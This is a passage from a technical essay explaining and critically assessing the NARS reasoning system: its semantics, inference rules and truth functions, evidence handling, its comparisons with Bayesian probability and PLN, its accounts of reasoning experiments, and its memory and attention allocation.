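This is a sensible account of how a system with limited knowledge should judge its beliefs, but it is less convincing as an account of the word "true". The piano was in the attic before anyone looked, and most people would say its being there made the robot's belief false. Wang doesn't have to explain the everyday meaning of "true", though, because NARS needs only a way to weigh beliefs by the evidence it has.

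He treats mathematical statements separately because their truth doesn't depend on experience, and he lets NARS use them with model-theoretic semantics. In 2001 he reserved a confidence of exactly 1 for mathematics and definitions. The 2010 specification uses that value only as a limiting case in describing the logic and excludes it from the system's beliefs, so those beliefs have no value that distinguishes a theorem from an observation.

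### Whether the words ever reach the world

In the five-term example, the system learns that a robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal, but it never encounters a robin. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words. In a related thought experiment from 1980, John Searle's Chinese room, a man follows a rule book so well that his written answers convince people outside the room that he knows Chinese, although he understands none of the conversation.

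A lack of grounding is also a practical problem. *Grounding Artificial General Intelligence with Robotics*, a 2024 conference abstract, gives the example of getting food from someone's cupboard, which requires an understanding of the surroundings that an ungrounded system may lack.

Renaming the terms in the example strengthens the objection. If "robin" becomes "hatchback", "swan" becomes "black cab", "bird" becomes "car", "swimmer" becomes "taxi" and "animal" becomes "vehicle", every sentence remains plausible and the pattern of relations stays the same. If meaning consists only of such relations, nothing in the system makes its terms about birds rather than cars.

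Wang replies in *Experience-Grounded Semantics* that the meaning of a term is its set of relations, which the system acquired through contact with its environment, and not a definition in other words, which would be circular. He adds that the inheritance relation has a built-in meaning because the inference rules act on it directly, so the system can make some use of even a sentence made up of unfamiliar words.

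Wang (2009), in *Embodiment*, adds that a dictionary is static, while a system's experience continues and includes the consequences of its own output. If NARS uses a Chinese word oddly, a user may correct it, and the correction becomes part of what the word means to the system. More experience would also help the system tell the birds from the cars, since birds lay eggs and cars need petrol. This answers the renaming example in practice, though it doesn't prove that a large enough body of sentences fits only one subject.

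The same paper argues that laptops have bodies, just as robots do. A laptop takes input through its keyboard and gives output through its screen, and its users are as real as the floor under a robot. In Wang's view, a system is "disembodied" when its experience has no effect on how it uses its symbols. Older symbolic programs were disembodied in this sense. If "Garfield" simply denotes a certain cat, the program uses the symbol the same way whether or not it has ever seen, touched or heard of him.

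NARS at that stage received only sentences, so "Garfield" got its meaning from terms such as "cat", "lazy" and "comic strip". Adding a camera would connect the name to images and bring its meaning closer to the human one. Wang had already allowed for this in *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience* by letting some nodes in the network of terms correspond to sensors or actions. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang says the core of NARS can stay the same while the sensors and tools around it vary. Two systems with very different sensors might share few concepts, even if they operated in the same house.

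Wang is right that typed sentences are real input and that a system without human senses can still be intelligent. But he uses "grounded" in a weaker sense than Harnad, who asked what connects a symbol to the thing it is about. A laptop that has only received sentences about robins is connected to the birds through the people who wrote those sentences, which may be enough to answer questions about robins. To pick one out in the garden, the system needs sensory links. Wang's theory allows for these links but doesn't show that NARS can learn them well.

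Searle's objection is harder to answer. The man in the room could keep notes on every exchange and apply the rules of NARS by hand, updating frequencies as corrections came in, and Searle would say that he still understood no Chinese. Cameras wouldn't change this, since Searle could treat their signals as more symbols for the man to process. Wang replies that experience gives the symbols meaning "to the system", but Searle denies that a program can do this. Because they disagree about what understanding is, a better-performing NARS would not settle the dispute.

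Critics now make the grounding objection to language models as well. *China's Embodied AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, quotes the complaint that such models must infer the meaning of words from their relations to each other. Wang's defence of linguistic experience applies here too. If sentences can ground the terms in NARS, text should be able to ground the words in a language model. He could still object that a language model's meanings stop changing once training ends, whereas meanings in NARS keep changing, but that objection concerns learning rather than grounding.

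### Concepts between symbols and networks

Wang and Thórisson return to the nature of these terms in *Concept-Centered Knowledge Representation*, a chapter in Robertson and Georgeon's *Situated Self-guided Learning* (2025). Symbolic AI represents knowledge with discrete symbols, usually one for each object or idea. Subsymbolic AI, which includes neural networks, spreads knowledge over many numbers that mean little individually. Wang and Thórisson call their approach "middle-out", and Wang summarises the chapter's claim as "NARS is neither symbolic nor subsymbolic".

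*NARS as an AGI*, a set of Wang's course notes, explains how terms in NARS differ from traditional symbols. A term names a pattern within the system, which may include perceptions and operations as well as words, rather than directly representing an outside object. The term "robin" is discrete and readable, like a symbol. But its meaning is spread over many weighted relations and shifts with experience, which makes it more like part of a neural network. Starting from concepts, the system can build upwards to abstract knowledge and downwards to sensory detail.

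In the lecture series *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang, Hammer and Johansson (2022) say that vectors, inference rules and data structures are equivalent in principle as ways to formalise an AI system. On that view, the reason to use concepts is that they are a convenient level at which to build a mind, which doesn't establish any limit on what the other approaches can represent.

Whether NARS is neither symbolic nor connectionist depends on how symbolic AI is defined. If the definition requires symbols to stand for outside objects, NARS is not symbolic. But NARS also has separate terms, a grammar and inference rules written by a person, and many researchers would call any such system symbolic. The "neither" claim is more useful for describing how NARS handles meaning than for classifying the system.

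Other researchers have tried to bridge that division in different ways. *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, a 2025 paper, also centres on concepts, roughly at the level of individual word meanings, but pairs discrete symbols with neural networks. Boleda, in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that language models already combine the two traditions, because their networks can represent both sharp categories and gradual differences, and training on language makes use of both. If she is right, language models share NARS's combination of the two kinds of representation. NARS is more distinctive in keeping an explicit record of how much evidence supports each belief, which its inference rules can use.

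## How NARS draws new conclusions and corrects old ones

NARS gets most of its beliefs by combining two beliefs it already has. Its inference rules determine the conclusion and how much evidence the premises provide for it. Another rule, revision, pools the evidence when the system has two separate beliefs about the same statement.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

NARS can combine two premises only if they share a term. Propositional logic has no such requirement. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) points out that in propositional logic, "If a man is not a man, then I am a god" is true because the first half is false. In NAL, the sentence would be true only if the system could derive the second half from the first.

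The position of the shared term, M, determines the type of inference. If M is the subject of one premise and the predicate of the other, the rule is deduction: birds are flyers and robins are birds, so robins are flyers. If M is the subject of both, the rule is induction: Tweety is a flyer and Tweety is a bird, so birds are flyers. If M is the predicate of both, the rule is abduction: birds are flyers and Tweety is a flyer, so Tweety is a bird. Classical logic accepts only the deduction. In the abduction example, for instance, Tweety could be a bat. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Charles Peirce described the three types as rearrangements of a single syllogism.

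A truth function computes the frequency and confidence of the conclusion from those of the premises. In the 2010 specification, Wang gives these functions for a conclusion of the form S → P:

| Rule | Premise 1 (f1, c1) | Premise 2 (f2, c2) | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | M → P | S → M | f1 f2 | f1 f2 c1 c2 |
| Induction | M → P | M → S | f1 | f2 c1 c2 / (f2 c1 c2 + k) |
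| Abduction | P → M | S → M | f2 | f1 c1 c2 / (f1 c1 c2 + k) |

*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) follows the 2025 second edition of Wang's textbook *Non-Axiomatic Logic* and gives the same deduction function. An inductive step in Xu's paper ends with a confidence of 0.31, the value the 2010 function gives for premises with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5.

Each pair of premises also supports a conclusion in the opposite direction, so the inductive pair about Tweety also yields "flyers are birds". NARS can also reverse a single premise. From "robins are birds" with a confidence of 0.9, it derives "birds are robins" with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.47. The frequency of 1 means only that all the evidence so far is positive, and a few examples of birds that aren't robins, such as swans, will quickly lower it.

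The rules work backwards from questions too. If a user asks whether Tweety is a flyer, and the system believes that birds are flyers, it can derive the question of whether Tweety is a bird. If the answer is yes, the system can answer the original question by deduction.

### Where the truth functions come from

Wang first assumes that every value is either 0 or 1 and works out what the conclusion should be in each case. He then looks for a simple formula using "and", "or" and "not" that gives those results. To extend the formula to values between 0 and 1, he replaces "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with x × y, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

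In the induction about Tweety, Tweety counts as evidence about birds only if Tweety is a bird. The amount of evidence therefore depends on the frequency of that premise and the confidence of both premises, so w = f2 × c1 × c2. The evidence is positive to the extent that Tweety also flies, so w+ = f1 × f2 × c1 × c2. Dividing w+ by w gives the frequency, f1, and the confidence is w / (w + k) as usual. Abduction works the same way, except that the premises share a property instead of an instance.

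Since w is always less than 1 here, a single inductive or abductive step can't reach a confidence of 0.5 when k = 1, but a deductive step can. If both premises have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, deduction yields a confidence of 0.81, while induction and abduction each yield 0.45. All three conclusions have a frequency of 1, so only the confidence reflects the greater risk of induction and abduction.

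The deduction function comes from the transitivity of inheritance, which leaves the designer more choice. In 2001, Wang used a different version:

f = f1 f2 / (f1 + f2 − f1 f2)

c = c1 c2 (f1 + f2 − f1 f2)

The two versions agree when both premises have a frequency of 1, but they treat negative premises differently. Suppose the system believes that Pingu is a penguin, and that the frequency of "penguins are flyers" is 0, both with confidence 0.9. Using the 2001 function, the system concludes with confidence 0.81 that Pingu doesn't fly, while the 2010 function gives a confidence of 0, so the system can't draw a conclusion.

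To reach the obvious conclusion, the system needs a negated statement such as "if something is a penguin, it does not fly", which the higher layers of the logic allow. Xu notes that in NAL, negating an implication is equivalent to negating its second half, so the system can derive this statement from the belief it already has.

### From three birds to a fourth

Suppose that k = 1 and every input has a confidence of 0.9. The system is told that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety flies. Induction gives "birds are flyers" with evidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the frequency is 1 and the confidence is 0.81 / 1.81, or 0.45. A second flying bird provides another 0.81 units. Revision adds the two amounts:

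w+ = w1+ + w2+

w = w1 + w2

If the beliefs come with a frequency and a confidence instead, each confidence corresponds to an amount of evidence, w1 = k c1 / (1 − c1) and w2 = k c2 / (1 − c2). The new frequency is the average of the old ones, weighted by evidence, and the new confidence follows from the total:

f = (w1 f1 + w2 f2) / (w1 + w2)

c = (w1 + w2) / (w1 + w2 + k)

A third bird doesn't fly, so it adds 0.81 units of negative evidence. The system then receives input about a fourth bird and uses deduction to estimate whether it flies.

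| Step | Positive / total evidence | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flying bird: "birds are flyers" | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| A second flying bird | 1.62 / 1.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| A bird that does not fly | 1.62 / 2.43 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Deduction: "the fourth bird is a flyer" | – | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The deduced belief has a confidence of 0.67 × 0.71 × 0.9, or about 0.43. With the 2001 function it would be 0.64. If somebody then reports, at confidence 0.9, that the fourth bird flies, the report counts as nine units of evidence and the deduced belief as only 0.74. Revision combines the two into a belief with frequency 0.97 and confidence 0.91.

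Revision is the only one of these rules that can give a conclusion more confidence than either premise, and it does so even when the premises disagree. If one user says the attic is always empty and another says it never is, both at confidence 0.9, revision gives a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.95. Confidence rises because it measures the amount of evidence rather than how well the evidence agrees.

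### Evidence stamps

Adding evidence is safe only if the system doesn't count the same evidence twice. NARS therefore gives each input a serial number and each belief a stamp that lists the serial numbers of the inputs behind it. If two beliefs' stamps share a serial number, the system can't use those beliefs together in revision or the syllogistic rules.

Suppose "Tweety is a bird" is input 1 and "Tweety is a flyer" is input 2. The induced belief "birds are flyers" has the stamp 1, 2. Without stamps, the system could combine this belief with input 1, deduce that Tweety is a flyer, and pool the result with input 2. Its confidence that Tweety flies would rise from 0.90 to 0.91 without any new evidence, and it could repeat the loop. The stamps block the deduction because both premises depend on input 1.

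When two beliefs about the same statement rest on overlapping evidence, NARS uses the one with the higher confidence for the current task. It can't subtract the shared evidence because it doesn't record how much each input contributed. This is cautious but wastes evidence. If two beliefs rest on ten inputs each and share only one, the system can't pool the other eighteen.

Stamps have a maximum length, so they can also miss an overlap. To combine two stamps, NARS interleaves their numbers and drops whatever doesn't fit. If the limit were four, combining 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, 6, 7, 8 would give 1, 5, 2, 6. A belief that rests on inputs 3 and 9 would then look independent, and revision would count input 3 twice. Wang accepts this as unavoidable for a system with limited resources. Beliefs with the longest histories are most at risk, and the system often relies on them most.

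The stamps also cover only what happens inside the system. If ten neighbours repeat the same rumour, NARS gives each report its own serial number and counts it as separate evidence. To discount the repetition, it would need beliefs about where the neighbours heard the rumour.

### The nine layers of the logic

Wang builds NAL in layers, each of which adds new kinds of sentences and the rules for them. The 2010 specification has eight layers and includes self-monitoring in the eighth. The 2013 first edition of *Non-Axiomatic Logic* puts self-monitoring in its own ninth layer.

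| Layer | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NAL-1 | Inheritance, evidence and the basic rules | Robins are birds |
| NAL-2 | Similarity, and sets that stand for individuals | Swans are similar to geese |
| NAL-3 | Intersections and differences of terms | Birds that swim |
| NAL-4 | Relations between several terms | Cats chase mice |
| NAL-5 | Statements about statements, implication and negation | If Tweety is a robin, Tweety is a bird |
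| NAL-6 | Variables | Whatever is a robin is a bird |
| NAL-7 | Events and their order in time | The light comes on before the door opens |
| NAL-8 | Operations and goals | Press the button to open the door |
| NAL-9 | Self-monitoring and self-control | Noticing that a task is taking too long |

Many of the higher rules have the same form as the basic ones. In NAL-5, for instance, implication behaves much as inheritance does in NAL-1, so deduction, induction and abduction also work on statements such as "if it rains, the path gets wet". NAL-2 adds analogy. If geese are flyers (frequency 1) and swans are similar to geese (frequency 0.8), both with confidence 0.9, the system derives that swans are flyers, with frequency 0.8 and confidence 0.65.

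An implementation need not include every layer. *DriftScript* (2026), which describes a programming language for NARS-style agents, leaves out the ninth.

### The dispute with probability theory

Wang's case against Bayesian methods goes back to a 1993 conference paper, *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, posted later as Wang (2013). The paper distinguishes two kinds of knowledge behind a probability. The implicit condition is the background knowledge that went into the starting probabilities, which may include statistics, rough estimates, and facts about things the system has no statements for. An explicit condition is a statement that the system later learns is true and uses to adjust its other probabilities by Bayes' theorem.

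An explicit condition must be a yes-or-no statement, belong to the system's existing set of statements, and have a starting probability above zero. Background knowledge has none of these limits, so a designer can build in knowledge at the start that the system could never learn later through explicit conditions.

Jeffrey's rule, which generalises Bayes' theorem, removes the first limit. If new evidence puts the probability of A at m, the rule changes the probability of every other statement x to:

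P′(x) = P(x | A) × m + P(x | not A) × (1 − m)

But the rule also replaces the old probability of A with m, however much evidence supported the old one. Suppose a robot has concluded from forty visits that the corner shop is probably open on Sundays, and a passer-by says it probably isn't. Under Jeffrey's rule, the robot adopts the passer-by's probability. Wang calls this updating, as opposed to revision. He accepts that updating is sometimes right, as when somebody has just shut a door that used to be open, but he thinks a reasoning system needs revision more often.

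A probability can be the same whether it is based on one observation or ten thousand, so it doesn't contain the information needed to revise a belief. Wang (2004), in *The limitation of Bayesianism*, concludes that one probability per belief isn't enough for a system that has to revise its beliefs.

A Bayesian can reply by storing more than one number, usually the two counts that define a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible long-run rate is. If both counts start at k/2 and the system adds its observations to them, the distribution's average is (w+ + k/2) / (w + k), which is exactly Wang's formula for expectation. Pooling two bodies of evidence again means adding the counts. Wang noted the similarity in 2001 but objected that the Bayesian version assumes a real long-run rate, while an open system can't know whether there is one.

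Bayesians can also take doubtful testimony into account without discarding the old opinion, by multiplying the old odds by a factor that measures how strongly the testimony favours the claim. With a factor of 1/4, a probability of 0.8 falls to 0.5, and a probability of 0.2 falls to 0.06. In 1993 Wang classed this method as updating, together with Jeffrey's rule. That classification seems wrong, because the old opinion affects the result.

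Wang's argument therefore works against a system that stores one number for each belief, but not against Bayesian methods in general. His point about new content is harder to answer, because somebody has to choose the set of statements and the starting probabilities before applying Bayes' theorem. Some Bayesians have proposed separate rules for how the set of statements can change. Bayesians also disagree about where the starting probabilities should come from, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* discusses as the problem of the priors.

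NARS avoids these difficulties by evaluating each statement on its own evidence, as though each statement had its own probability distribution. The tradeoff is that its beliefs are not guaranteed to be consistent with one another.

NARS also makes an independence assumption. Multiplying two values to get "x and y" is justified only if knowing one gives no information about the other. Wang assumes this holds when the premises come from different inputs, but different inputs can still concern related facts.

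Suppose the system believes that birds are flyers (frequency 0.9) and that penguins are birds (frequency 1), both at confidence 0.9. It deduces that penguins are flyers, with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.73. It also has direct evidence, at confidence 0.9, that penguins never fly. The two beliefs about penguins flying have stamps that don't overlap, so revision pools them and lowers the frequency of "penguins are flyers" to 0.21.

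This is more reasonable than it looks. A statistician with data on only nine penguins might also use other birds as a first guess and end up with a similar figure. But the statistician would decide how much weight to give that guess based on how much species differ. In NARS, the truth functions set the weight, here at 2.7 units of evidence, regardless of how much species differ.

### Probabilistic Logic Networks

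Ben Goertzel and colleagues developed Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a logic for general AI. They originally meant it to resemble NARS when evidence is scarce and Bayesian statistics when evidence is plentiful. Like NARS, PLN attaches two numbers to each statement; in PLN they are called strength and confidence. Unlike NARS, PLN also gives each term a probability, the chance that a randomly chosen object in the current context is an instance of the term.

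In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, Goertzel (2024) asked what happens when PLN has almost no information about term probabilities. He simplified the PLN formulas by removing the parts that depend on these probabilities, and worked through one numerical example each for deduction, induction and abduction. He compared PLN and NARS on the product of strength and confidence, which he calls the power of a conclusion. In NARS this product is the lower end of the frequency interval.

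His NARS figures use k = 0.5 and the 2001 deduction function. The table's last column gives results for the same premises with the 2010 functions and k = 1.

| Rule | PLN | NARS in Goertzel's comparison | NARS with 2010 functions, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Induction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Abduction | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The match is much weaker with the current functions. For deduction, PLN's strength and NARS's frequency are both 0.42, but PLN's confidence is 0.72 and NARS's is 0.30. The near-perfect match for induction depends on the choice of k.

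Goertzel also reports a lower figure for deduction, 0.23, using another PLN formula that makes assumptions about the shape of concepts. This figure seems to be a mistake. The formula divides by the sum of the two strengths or by 1, whichever is smaller, but the calculation divides by 1.3. Dividing by 1 gives 0.30 again.

Goertzel doesn't claim that PLN reduces to NARS, and he leaves larger simulations to future work. When PLN has reliable term probabilities, he expects individual rules in the two systems to give extremely different results, especially for induction and abduction, where PLN relies on Bayes' theorem.

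Medical diagnosis shows what NARS loses by leaving these probabilities out. Suppose 90% of people with measles have a rash, 5% of other people do, and Ann has a rash. If one person in a thousand has measles, Bayes' theorem gives Ann a 2% chance of having it. If one in ten has measles, her chance is 67%. When the premises have confidence 0.9, abduction in NARS gives a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.42 in both cases, because the rule doesn't include how common measles is.

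NARS can add this information in a separate step. It can start from the belief that people generally don't have measles, deduce that Ann doesn't, and pool this conclusion with the result of the abduction. If the belief about people in general has a confidence of 0.99, the pooled frequency is 0.08 when measles is rare and 0.24 when it is common. The base rate now affects the result, but too little, because revision averages it with the evidence from the rash, while Bayes' theorem uses the rash to multiply the odds.

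Term probabilities also have drawbacks. PLN has to specify a context for its inferences because a term's probability varies with context. In Goertzel's example, "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but less probable in cosmic physics. PLN also has to infer most term probabilities because it can't observe them directly. NARS can start reasoning about an unfamiliar disease without any estimate of how common it is, though PLN would be more useful to a doctor who has that estimate.

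### Wason's cards and the Linda problem

Wang also uses this account of evidence to reinterpret two famous experiments on human reasoning. In Peter Wason's selection task, a person sees four cards that show A, D, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the person has to turn over only the cards needed to test it.

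The standard answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. According to Big Think, more than 90% of Wason's subjects got it wrong. They typically chose A alone or A and 4.

The standard answer assumes that only counterexamples matter. In NARS, a vowel with an even number is positive evidence and a vowel with an odd number is negative evidence, and both affect the truth value. Turning over the 4 may therefore produce useful evidence, so choosing it is no longer a mistake.

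But the 7 is just as useful as the 4 on this account, since either card provides one unit of evidence if there is a vowel on the back. NARS's definition of evidence explains why people might choose the 4, but not why they prefer it to the 7. Wang could add that "even number" is more active in memory because the rule mentions it, which is plausible but requires an extra assumption.

The content of the rule also matters. *Psychology Classics* (2012) describes a 1971 experiment by Wason and Diana Shapiro, who used the rule "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car". People were much more likely to check the card that could reveal a counterexample, the one with another means of transport. The evidence has the same structure in both versions, so NARS would have to explain the improvement by people's experience of travel. That explanation fits the theory well, but the definition of evidence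 alone would not have predicted the improvement.

*NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition* claims that traditional normative models can't explain such results. This claim is too strong for the selection task. The supplement to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* lists sixteen theories of the task, some based on probability. One of these, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's 1994 theory, assumes that people choose the most informative cards and that the things a rule mentions are usually rare. It predicts that people will prefer the 4 to the 7.

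In the Linda problem, people read about a woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Many then judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This breaks the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) base this rule on extensions, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. They argue that people often judge instead by how representative a description is.

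NARS counts shared properties as evidence, just as it does shared instances. Suppose the system associates four properties with bank tellers, and Linda has one and lacks the other three. The frequency of "Linda is a bank teller" is then 0.25. "Feminist bank teller" has the same four properties and, say, four more that come from "feminist", all of which Linda has. The frequency of "Linda is a feminist bank teller" is therefore 5/8, or about 0.63, so the system ranks this description above "bank teller", as most people do.

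This is a reasonable account of how well a description fits Linda, but acting on it can guarantee the system a loss. Wang interprets expectation as the rate at which the system would bet on a statement. With k = 1, the expectation is 0.30 for "bank teller" and 0.61 for "feminist bank teller". Somebody could sell the system a bet on the second for 0.61 and buy a bet on the first from it for 0.30. The system would then lose at least 0.31 whatever Linda's job turns out to be. Wang ensures that the expectations of a statement and its negation add up to 1, which prevents the simplest sure losses, but not this one.

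Part of the disagreement is about how people interpret the question. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes many studies that tested whether the answers are real reasoning errors or come from reading the question differently. If people think they are being asked which description suits Linda better, NARS explains their answers well, and they haven't broken any rule of probability.

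So far, NARS has explained these results after the fact more than it has predicted them. Psychologists had published both experiments long before Wang applied his theory to them. His definitions explain why people might count confirming cases and shared properties, and he didn't need a separate mechanism for each experiment. But the definitions don't specify how large the effects should be. Other researchers have found, for example, that the conjunction error becomes more common as the probabilities of the two parts move further apart. One rival theory explains the error, along with three other biases, as the result of ordinary probability plus random noise in memory.

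Wang presents NARS as a model of how a system should reason under its limits, so it doesn't have to match human behaviour in detail. To turn it into a psychological theory, someone would have to set the value of k, the contents of memory and their priorities in advance, and then calculate how many people would choose each card.

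## How NARS divides limited time and memory

The rules of NARS determine what follows from a pair of beliefs, but not which pair to combine. If a system has 10,000 beliefs and each shares a term with 100 others, there are half a million pairs. At a thousand inferences a second, going through them once would take more than eight minutes, which is too long for a robot that smells smoke. By then the system would also have many new conclusions to combine, along with any input that had arrived in the meantime.

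*Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Wang, Hammer and Johansson, 2022) distinguishes logic, which determines what the system could infer, from control, which selects what it actually infers. Wang's Temple University course notes, *Memory and Control*, describe two extreme cases in which selection would be easy. A system with enough time could try everything, and a system that already knew which steps led to the answer could take only those steps. NARS can rely only on its record of what proved useful before, which is better than choosing at random but gives no guarantee.

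### Memory as a network of concepts

Because two premises must share a term, NARS groups its tasks and beliefs into concepts, one for each term. The statement robin → bird belongs to the concepts "robin" and "bird". It also has its own concept, because a whole statement can serve as a term in a larger one. Wang explains in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that the system sends each newly derived task to all three kinds of concept. This narrows the search, since the system never has to check whether a belief about locks combines with one about robins.

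*The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source implementation of NARS. OpenNARS keeps one copy of each task and links it to every relevant concept. Each link has its own priority, so the same task can have high priority in one concept and low priority in another. Other links connect each compound term to its parts, and the system follows these to find beliefs.

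OpenNARS stores each belief with its statement, in a small table that can hold several truth values for that statement. It keeps the older values even after revision has combined them, because the most confident value may share evidence with the current task, which would rule it out.

OpenNARS keeps long-term and short-term items together in this network, and how long an item lasts depends on its priority. However, new tasks first pass through short-term buffers, which delete any task that has waited too long. By default, a buffer covers only the current moment and the one before it.

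### One working cycle

Suppose a user has asked whether robins are animals. The system believes that birds are animals, and somebody has just told it that robins are birds. Both statements have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. A cycle might then go as follows:

1. The system selects a concept, here "bird".
2. It selects a task from that concept, the new judgment that robins are birds.
3. It follows a link to a belief, that birds are animals.
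4. It applies the rules that fit the pair. Deduction gives "robins are animals", with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.81.
5. It adjusts the priorities of the items it used and puts them back.
6. It places the conclusion in a buffer as a new task. Once the conclusion enters memory and meets the user's question, the system reports it as the best answer so far.

The question stays in memory but gets less of the system's time. OpenNARS rates how fully it has achieved each task from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this rating is the confidence of the best answer, here 0.81. It then multiplies the question's priority by 1 − 0.81, so a priority of 0.8 falls to 0.15. The link that led to the useful belief gains in quality and stays active longer.

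The first three steps could easily have gone differently. If the system had selected "robin" and a belief about worms, the user would still be waiting for an answer. The design does guarantee that each call to the inference engine finishes within a fixed time, on the order of milliseconds, however much the system has in memory.

### Priority, durability and quality

Each task, link and concept has a budget of three numbers. Priority sets the item's current share of processing time and its chance of staying in memory. Priority is relative, so a task with a priority of 0.4 gets all the time if it is alone, but only a third if the one other task has a priority of 0.8. Durability sets how slowly the priority decays. After a fixed period, a priority of p becomes p × d, where d is the durability. Quality reflects the item's lasting value and sets a floor for the decay. For example, if the system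 parameter that scales this floor is 0.1, the priority of an item with a quality of 1 won't fall below 0.1.

Suppose a robot has to find the source of a burning smell and also work out which neighbour owns a stray cat. The first task starts with a priority of 0.9 and a durability of 0.5, the second with 0.3 and 0.9. If nothing but decay affects them and quality is too low to matter, their priorities change like this:

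| Periods elapsed | Burning smell | Stray cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The smell's share of attention is three times the cat's at first, but the cat's share is larger after about two periods. In *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, Wang adds up a task's shares over its whole life and gets −p / ln d. The total is 1.30 for the smell and 2.85 for the cat, so the less urgent task gets more than twice as much time overall.

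Decay alone would let an urgent task, such as responding to a fire, slip down the list, but OpenNARS also raises a task's priority when an identical task arrives. It merges the two and combines their priorities as p1 + p2 − p1p2. If a fire alarm's priority has decayed to 0.45 and an identical alarm arrives with a priority of 0.9, the merged task has a priority of about 0.95.

Updating every item in every cycle would take too long, so OpenNARS applies the decay only when it returns an item to storage after using it. Wang and colleagues call this "lazy forgetting" and acknowledge that it only roughly approximates continuous decay. An item the system never selects keeps its priority.

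### Why NARS draws from a bag

OpenNARS keeps its concepts and links in bags. A bag holds a fixed number of items and returns one at random, favoring those with higher priority. Suppose a robot's memory contains three concepts, and the chance of selecting each is exactly proportional to its priority, which OpenNARS only approximates. The table compares the bag with a strict queue, which always returns the highest-priority item, assuming priorities stay fixed.

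| Concept | Priority | Chance per draw | Expected draws in 1,000 | Draws from a strict queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 62% | 615 | 1,000 |
| Door | 0.4 | 31% | 308 | 0 |
| Garden | 0.1 | 8% | 77 | 0 |

In practice, priorities fall with use, so a strict queue would eventually reach "door" if no new input arrived. But as long as new input keeps "kitchen" and "door" above 0.1, the queue never reaches "garden", a problem engineers call starvation. With the bag, the system has a 98% chance of selecting "garden" at least once in fifty draws.

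Occasionally drawing low-priority concepts matters because priorities are estimates based on limited experience. For example, a robot that never considers the garden will not work out that a pipe has burst there. If an occasional draw leads to a useful conclusion, the concept's priority can rise. However, the robot will also spend some time considering the garden when nothing is wrong there.

A relevant input brings a concept back into use faster than chance selection does. If someone mentions the garden and the new link arrives with a priority of 0.6, the formula used for merged tasks raises the concept's priority from 0.1 to 0.64, and its chance of selection rises from 8% to 35%. Older tasks in the concept also become more likely to be processed, so the robot may suddenly answer a question about the garden that it had long neglected. Wang and colleagues suggest this as an explanation of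 inspiration.

Wang distinguishes relative forgetting, in which an item is still in memory but the system rarely gets to it, from absolute forgetting, in which the system deletes the item. If the robot's bag has room for only three concepts and a fourth arrives at 0.3, the system deletes "garden" and its links, and has to build the concept again if gardens come up later.

This policy seems to put knowledge that a system needs rarely but badly, such as where the fire extinguisher is, most at risk. High quality helps, but with the parameter at 0.1 it can't keep an item's priority above 0.1, which is little protection in a crowded memory. Wang and colleagues describe a possible addition, a larger store on disk for inactive concepts, which the system would use like a notebook. This store would also have a fixed size.

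### Case-by-case problem solving

*Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (Wang, 2009) explains why NARS may process the same problem differently a second time. How the system processes a task depends on which beliefs it selects and in what order, and that selection depends on everything else in memory at the time.

Suppose a guest with a nut allergy asks the robot whether a pie is safe. The robot first selects its belief that apple pies usually contain no nuts, and says yes with low confidence. It keeps working on the question, reaches a belief that this bakery puts ground almonds in its pastry, and says no with higher confidence. If the robot had been busy with dinner, it might have stopped at the first answer or deleted the question before finding any answer.

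The system may return to a question even after answering it. It can also keep a question that it derived along the way, such as whether the bakery uses nuts in its bread, after dropping the question about the pie. Wang considers this worthwhile because the result may help with later tasks. For the same reason, the system usually answers a repeated question sooner.

The nearest conventional technique is the anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any point for an answer and gives better answers the longer it runs. Wang expects NARS to improve with time too, but he measures improvement mainly by confidence. Higher confidence doesn't guarantee a better answer, since false information with high confidence could lead NARS to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. NARS also differs in that the same amount of time doesn't always produce the same result. Wang accepts that his approach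 gives up predictability, repeatability and reliability in exchange for flexibility, and he recommends it only where no suitable algorithm is available or the system lacks the resources to run one.

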